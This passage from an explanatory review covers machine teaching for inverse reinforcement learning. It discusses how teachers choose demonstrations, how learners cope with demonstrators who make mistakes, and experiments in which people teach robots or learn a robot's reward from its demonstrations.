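A second teacher knows neither the rule nor the weights. It tests the learner after every five demonstrations, then demonstrates from the starting state where the learner's return differs most from its own. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried both teachers in a driving simulator with 40 lanes of eight types. The learner could already avoid cars and stones. The second teacher concentrated on lanes with grass, pedestrians or a carpool restriction, and both teachers taught the learner much faster than one that chose lanes at random.

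Watching the learner did not help when the learner could not represent the reward. In another experiment, the carpool lane was worth 1 without police nearby and −5 with them, which a weighted sum of the learner's features could not express. The teacher that watched the learner kept returning to that lane because the learner kept failing there, and its learner ended up worse overall than one taught at random. The problem went away when the learner could also use squared terms.

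A teacher's picture of the learner can also go out of date, for instance when several people teach the same robot. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated four teachers who took turns and did not see one another's lessons. They taught with comparisons of two trajectories instead of demonstrations. The number of comparisons needed to reach a set level of agreement with the true weights grew in proportion to the number of features:

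| Who chooses the comparisons | Comparisons per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 |
| Teachers who always know what the learner knows | 0.8 |
| Teachers who know only their own lessons | 1.1 |
| The same teachers, after a statement from the learner at each turn | 0.95 |

The statement in the last row is a comparison whose answer the learner already knows. The learner picks the comparison that should do the most to correct the teacher's outdated picture of what the learner believes. When the learner summarised its average belief instead, the teachers needed fewer comparisons with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

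### Demonstrators that make mistakes

So far the teacher has always acted optimally. On the six-cell grid with true weights −1 and −4, suppose the teacher makes one mistake and goes left from the top right corner, through the grey cell. A learner that enforces every constraint concludes that w₁ ≥ 2.539·w₀. The true weights violate this, since −4 is less than −2.539, so the learner rules them out, and no later demonstration can reverse that. If the teacher then demonstrates the detour correctly, the learner becomes certain that w₁ = 2.539·w₀, although the true ratio is 4.

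A smaller mistake can do more harm. Suppose the teacher bumps into the wall once in the bottom left corner before going up to the exit. It loses 0.81 by doing this, compared with 1.31 for crossing the grey cell. The learner infers from the bump that delay does no harm, so white cells cannot have a negative weight. It infers from the correct demonstration starting in the top right corner that they cannot have a positive weight either, which leaves a white weight of 0 and a negative grey weight. This is the edge reward under which the learner may never leave the grid, with a policy loss of about 7.2.

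A learner can tolerate slips by using the Boltzmann model, but then it has to assume how reliable the demonstrator is. Villin and colleagues showed that a wrong assumption is fairly harmless. Action probabilities depend only on the reliability multiplied by the reward, so a demonstrator that is twice as reliable as assumed looks like one whose reward weights are all twice as large. In their analysis, the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error. The model covers only random slips, in which worse actions are rarer, and not a demonstrator that has never learned part of the task.

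*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* deals with that case without a model of how people err. Each demonstrator has an allowance, an upper limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their allowances. In the grid, an allowance of at least 1.31 for the trip through the grey cell would keep the true weights. The reward's scale must be fixed in advance, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any allowance by shrinking all the weights.

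If the allowances are correct, more demonstrators can only narrow the set of rewards, and the true reward stays in it. The paper proves that the set comes close to the reward equivalence class in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their allowances are small. In the second, some demonstrator's allowance rules out each reward that would make optimal behaviour look clearly inferior. No demonstrator needs to be good overall in the second situation, but the allowances must be tight and the demonstrators must be good at different things.

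The experiments used 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each knew a single different portal. The comparison method, maximum-entropy IRL, fitted one reward to all the demonstrations together. The table gives the shortfall of truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps:

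| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Allowances | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Allowances | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row is the most striking because none of its demonstrators knew more than one portal in 20. Maximum entropy hardly improved there because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

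This shortfall measures optimal behaviour by the learner's reward, whereas the policy loss measures the learner's behaviour by the true reward. A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on the shortfall. To avoid such rewards, the method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

A test with a small language model used a different measure, which was how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward cannot exploit this measure and would get 50%. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the trained model scored the fully correct answer higher 75% of the time, while maximum entropy averaged 32%.

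The paper treats the allowances as settings to tune when they are unknown, and uses 0.1 for every demonstrator in the grids. An allowance that is too small can exclude the true reward, just as a single wrong action does under strict constraints, and one that is too large rules out very few rewards. The method also needs far more data than a minimal teaching set contains. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories, so the results with 20 demonstrators used 2,000 trajectories.

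## Experiments with human teachers and human learners

A learner gains from assuming a deliberate teacher only if people choose informative demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes tested whether they do, using the two maps and four tasks from their simulations. They recruited 80 people online and assigned 20 to each task. In each group, ten people read a short explanation of what makes a path informative.

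### Choosing where to start

The participants had to teach a robot to cross the terrain of a foreign planet. When they clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from there, so they only had to choose the starting point. They could then submit or discard the path. Tasks 1 and 2 allowed one demonstration. Tasks 3 and 4 allowed several, but the instructions asked for as few as possible. Everyone earned 25 cents, and the person who trained the best learner with the fewest examples won $4.

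According to the explanation, the best paths show all types of terrain and start where several routes are good options. A path reveals little if the alternatives are obviously bad. The other participants read only that they should try to choose the most informative paths.

Five of the 40 people without the explanation gave an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 who had it. Chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred times. Cakmak and Lopes also scored each set by the share of weight space it left possible, so lower is better:

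| Task | Optimal teachers, without and with the explanation | Space left without it | Space left with it | Best possible | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both terrains cost the same | 3 and 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% | 0.69 |
| 2: dark terrain costs ten times more | 0 and 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | below 0.05 |
| 3: two equal targets | 2 and 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| 4: one target worth twice the other | 0 and 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | 0.06 |

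Cakmak and Lopes write that only Task 3 showed a significant effect, but in their table only Task 2 does. The means and standard deviations for Task 2 fit the table's result, so the error is probably in the text.

Even with the explanation, most people were far from the best possible score. In Task 2, four of the ten found the best starting square and left 0.06% of the space. The group averaged 30%, so the other six must have left about 50% on average, hardly better than the people without the explanation. The explanation therefore helped in Task 2 almost entirely by leading more people to the best starting square.

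Some people assumed the longest path would be the most informative (Tasks 2 and 4). Others started very close to the goal (Tasks 1 and 2), where the agent has no real choice. A few tried to include obstacles in the path (Task 4), and some stopped after too few demonstrations (Tasks 3 and 4). The people who did well without the explanation succeeded by more than luck. One of them described looking for paths with many crossroads and both kinds of terrain, much as the explanation advised.

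### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked whether people act differently when they show a task than when they simply do it. They fixed the start and let people choose the route, the reverse of Cakmak and Lopes's design.

Their model of a teacher has three layers. The first is a person who is only doing the task and who follows the Boltzmann model, taking better actions more often. The second is an observer who watches a trajectory j and applies Bayes' rule to work out which reward R the person is pursuing:

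P(observer infers R | j) ∝ P(doing j | R) × P(R)

The third is a teacher who predicts what the observer will infer and favours trajectories that lead to the right answer:

P(showing j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most telling trajectory.

A small grid with two rows of three squares shows the effect. The agent starts in the bottom middle, and the goal is either X in the top left corner or Y in the top right. Ignore walls and moves back down, and suppose that a person doing the task makes a best move 90% of the time, split evenly if there are two. There are two equally short routes to X:

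| Route to X | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's confidence in X | How often a teacher takes it (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 40.5% | 1% | 97.6% | 69% |
| Up, then left | 40.5% | 4.5% | 90% | 31% |

A person who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either route. A teacher prefers to go left first, because going up first would also make sense for someone heading to Y. Ho and colleagues proved that a teacher in this grid is always more likely to take the outer route.

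The teacher's formula includes no penalty for the teacher's own steps. When steps carry little penalty, the model therefore predicts that the teacher will loop back to a square to repeat an informative move.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know the goal, did on the task after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, which each came up two or three times, the model predicts that teachers will prefer a particular approach. The group showing a partner took that approach an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 times for the group only doing the task (p < 0.001).

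The model predicts no difference for the third goal, but the people who were showing changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for those who were not showing. Ho and colleagues suggest that the people showing were trying to signal a direct line to the goal, which is hard to do on a grid that allows no diagonal moves.

The second experiment was closer to teaching a reward. The grid had a goal and tiles in three colours, each of which was either safe or cost two points. The 58 participants all knew which colours were safe, and half of them had to show this to someone who would then cross a different grid. Three measures differed between the groups, all with p < 0.01:

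| Measure | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 87% | 82% |
| Squares revisited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

The two groups won about the same number of points. Teachers could wander over safe tiles without losing points. People might loop less if every step lost them points.

Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that does not assume the demonstrator is teaching. It recovered weights closer to the true ones from people who were showing than from people who were doing. Ho and colleagues plot this gain but do not state its size. They also required every weight except the goal's to be zero or negative. Without this limit, the algorithm might have inferred from the loops that safe tiles are rewarding. Loops would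 also mislead a learner that discounts rewards and enforces every constraint, because they cause a needless delay, like the bump into the wall in the six-cell grid.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, returned to these demonstrations with a fuller model in which the teacher weighs the points earned against what the observer will learn. For people who were showing the task, this model fitted much better than ordinary planning, even when ordinary planning could include random errors, so their detours were not just carelessness. For people who were only doing the task, any improvement over ordinary planning was no larger than chance would explain.

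New participants then watched the demonstrations and judged whether each colour was safe. Watching someone who had been showing the task raised their odds of a correct judgement by about half. A viewer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 86%.

### Teaching people how a car drives

A machine can also be the teacher and a person the learner. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, wanted to help passengers predict how a self-driving car would behave. Their simulated car weighed five features, including its distance from another car and how hard it accelerated. They chose examples from 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other car.

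A single example was enough for a learner that enforces exact constraints to identify the reward. In the chosen situation, every other candidate reward led to a slightly different best trajectory, so the learner could rule them all out, but a person can't see such small differences.

Huang and colleagues therefore designed five models of less exact learners. Some of these learners rule out a reward only if its best trajectory is far enough from the one they saw, while others consider it less likely the farther away it is. The models also differ in whether distance means a difference in reward, a physical distance between trajectories, or a different manoeuvre. For each model, a greedy algorithm chose up to ten examples to best teach such a learner.

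Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could name the car's two possible goals at the end. Each person saw one set of examples. Then, in each of six new situations, they chose which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating was added to their score if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong.

People learned best from the examples chosen using the model that rules out rewards by physical distance. They did significantly better with these than with examples from the exact model (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores. A standard correction for five comparisons would require p < 0.01, so the result is suggestive at most. Most of the other models did little better than the exact one. The number of examples in a set was almost unrelated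 to how well people did.

Another 28 people saw eight situations drawn at random. They seemed to do better than those who saw the single exact example. People who saw the best model's examples did better than those who saw the random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. This can't happen to a learner that reasons perfectly from constraints, because a correct example never rules out the true reward.

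Huang and colleagues then added examples until each of eight kinds of manoeuvre appeared at least once. This is also a covering requirement, but it covers manoeuvres instead of constraints. They tested the extended sets on 53 more people in two groups. The best model's examples, extended in this way, taught people better than random examples did (p = 0.049), though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not corrected for multiple comparisons. Random examples that covered all eight manoeuvres were not significantly better than ordinary random ones (p = 0.159).

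The 2019 journal version of *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* concludes that its candidate models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples, and proposes a stronger model.

### SCOT with human learners

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested SCOT's demonstrations on people. In one of its three games, a robot delivers a package and tries to avoid mud. Its reward falls by 1 for each step and by 3 for mud, so it goes around mud if this takes two extra steps but not if it takes four. Participants knew which features affected the reward but not by how much, and plain shapes replaced the mud and the package so that nobody could guess the amounts.

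After the demonstrations in each game, participants had to draw the robot's best path on six new maps, two easy, two medium and two hard. Lee and colleagues defined a test's difficulty by the range of weights that make its answer optimal. If many weights lead to the same path, a learner can find it with only a rough idea of the reward. This measure predicted performance well. Across two studies with 162 people, participants found the best path in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

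In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game. One group saw SCOT's sets, which contain all the information that an ideal learner needs. The other two groups saw equally many demonstrations that contained less information:

| Demonstrations | Best path found |
|---|---|
| Least informative | 67% |
| Moderately informative | 65% |
| SCOT | 61% |

The differences are not significant, and with 18 people per group the study could have missed a moderate advantage for any of the sets. Still, the results show no sign that people learn more from the sets that would teach an ideal learner the most. People also rated SCOT's demonstrations the least informative of the three.

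Lee and colleagues then adapted the sets and showed 108 people five demonstrations per game. They sorted candidate demonstrations from easy to hard by the size of the remaining range of weights. One group saw easy demonstrations first and SCOT's last, a second saw them in reverse order, and a third saw only hard ones. Within each group, half of the participants saw maps with little clutter that looked alike from one to the next, so that both a change in the robot's path and its cause stood out. The other half saw cluttered maps that differed more from one another.

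People who saw the demonstrations from easy to hard did almost exactly as well as people who saw them from hard to easy. Lee and colleagues suspect their measure of information was part of the problem. It compares the robot's path with paths that deviate by one action and then follow the robot's policy again, and these are often not the alternatives a person has in mind.

### Choosing demonstrations that surprise the learner

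In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons replaced these alternatives with paths that the learner might expect. Suppose a person has seen the robot take a two-step detour around mud. They now know that mud is bad, but not how bad, and may expect the robot to take a four-step detour too. A demonstration in which the robot goes straight through the mud instead would surprise them and put an upper limit on how bad mud can be.

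To find such demonstrations, the algorithm samples weights w′ that the person might still believe and works out the best policy π′ for each. A demonstration of the robot's policy π from the same start then gives the constraint

w·( μ(π) − μ(π′) ) ≥ 0

The algorithm picks the demonstration whose constraints, taken over all the sampled beliefs, shrink the range of possible weights the most. It then updates the beliefs and repeats.

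Lee and colleagues compared this method with their earlier one on 216 people, four of whom they excluded as outliers. Participants saw five to seven demonstrations per game and could watch them again, which the 2021 study had not allowed. By the end, every set left the same range of weights, so an ideal learner would have done equally well with any of them. People did not:

| Change to the demonstrations | Easy tests, with and without the change | Hard tests, with and without the change |
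|---|---|---|
| From easy to hard, instead of hard ones only (2021) | 89% and 85% | 34% and 46% |
| Simple maps that look alike, instead of cluttered and varied ones (2021) | No significant difference | 45% and 31% |
| Chosen to surprise the learner, instead of by the 2021 method (2022) | 83% and 90% | 44% and 37% |

None of the three changes had a significant effect on performance across all tests. The clearest gain came from simpler maps on hard tests (p < 0.001), although this change adds no information for an ideal learner. The other two differences on hard tests were borderline (p of about 0.05). Surprising demonstrations took people more effort and significantly lowered performance on easy tests.

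The first row suggests that some people were imitating rather than inferring a reward, since they did best on tests that resembled what they had seen. Comments from the 2021 participants also suggest this. Some wrote about trade-offs, while others wrote about memorising the patterns of each level. Two coders found that comments about trade-offs were more common overall. These made up 68% of the comments in the study with five demonstrations per game, but 32% in the study with two or three. People may need several examples before they think about the reward behind them.

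The 2022 study also tested teaching fewer features at a time, starting with how mud compares with steps. This had no significant effect, but each game had only three features, so there was little to simplify.

### Adding tests and wrong answers

A teacher can test learners to find out which constraints they have missed. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) compared open-loop teaching, in which people only watch demonstrations, with versions that add tests, corrections and remedial lessons. According to Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, feedback on the tests improved people's predictions. The thesis also reports that graded lessons produced a similar improvement in the 2022 study, but that study found no overall effect.

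Narayan kept the demonstrations and the feedback and changed the tests. The control group predicted the robot's path on a new map. A second group also explained their predictions in writing. A third group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it and then drew the right one. Narayan took these wrong paths from the most common mistakes in the earlier data, such as cutting through mud that the robot would go around, as if the mud carried a smaller penalty than two steps. A wrong path and its correction amount to a comparison between two trajectories for an ideal learner, but the wrong path may also expose a specific false belief when the learner is a person.

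The study had 39 participants, and 30 of them returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly in the first test (p = 0.53), in the second (p = 0.87) or in the change between them (p = 0.59). The control group got slightly worse between the tests and the other two got slightly better. The thesis presents this as a sign of better retention, but with 8 to 12 people per group it could easily be chance. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

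The written explanations are more informative about how people learn. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 mostly described weighing costs and rewards, and only two mostly described copying earlier demonstrations. The 15 also predicted the robot's behavior better than most of the others. This doesn't show that reasoning about rewards caused the better predictions, since people who have understood the costs will find it easier to write about them.

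### Reading human demonstrations as lessons

The participants in Cakmak and Lopes's study knew that they were teaching, had a prize to aim for and could not demonstrate a wrong route. Without the explanation, 35 of their 40 choices still missed the optimal set. A learner that treats its teacher's skill as certain, such as BIO-IRL with a high λ, would tend to count those 35 choices as evidence against the true reward. It would tend to do the same with the 23 of 40 choices that missed the optimal set even with the explanation.

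Data from people who are not teaching are probably even less suitable. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, people who were only doing the task took efficient routes. A learner that mistook such a route for teaching could infer that the colours the route did not cross were dangerous, much as Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot inferred that grass was forbidden.

The weaker assumption that a demonstrator is trying to communicate may do little harm when it is false. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues told some viewers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, which raised their odds of a correct judgement by about 14%. The effect did not differ significantly between demonstrations by people who had been showing the task and by people who had only been doing it. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, but the false assumption did not badly mislead these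 viewers.

A learner can also treat the demonstrator's intention as unknown and infer it together with the reward. Ho and colleagues built an observer that does this, and it assigned a significantly higher probability of intending to inform to people who had been showing the task than to those who had not. The observer infers intention from the route, and a detour over several safe colours suggests teaching. It would have had less evidence in Cakmak and Lopes's experiment, because the program drew every route and all of them were efficient.

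A skilled teacher chooses examples for a particular learner, and most people have more practice teaching other people than teaching algorithms. For a human learner, it makes sense to show the car merging behind as well as in front, even if the second example adds no constraint on the reward. A learner that assumes SCOT chose the examples might look for a reward under which both are necessary. To avoid this mistake, it would need a model of how people teach one another, and the models that Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested capture only part of how people learn.
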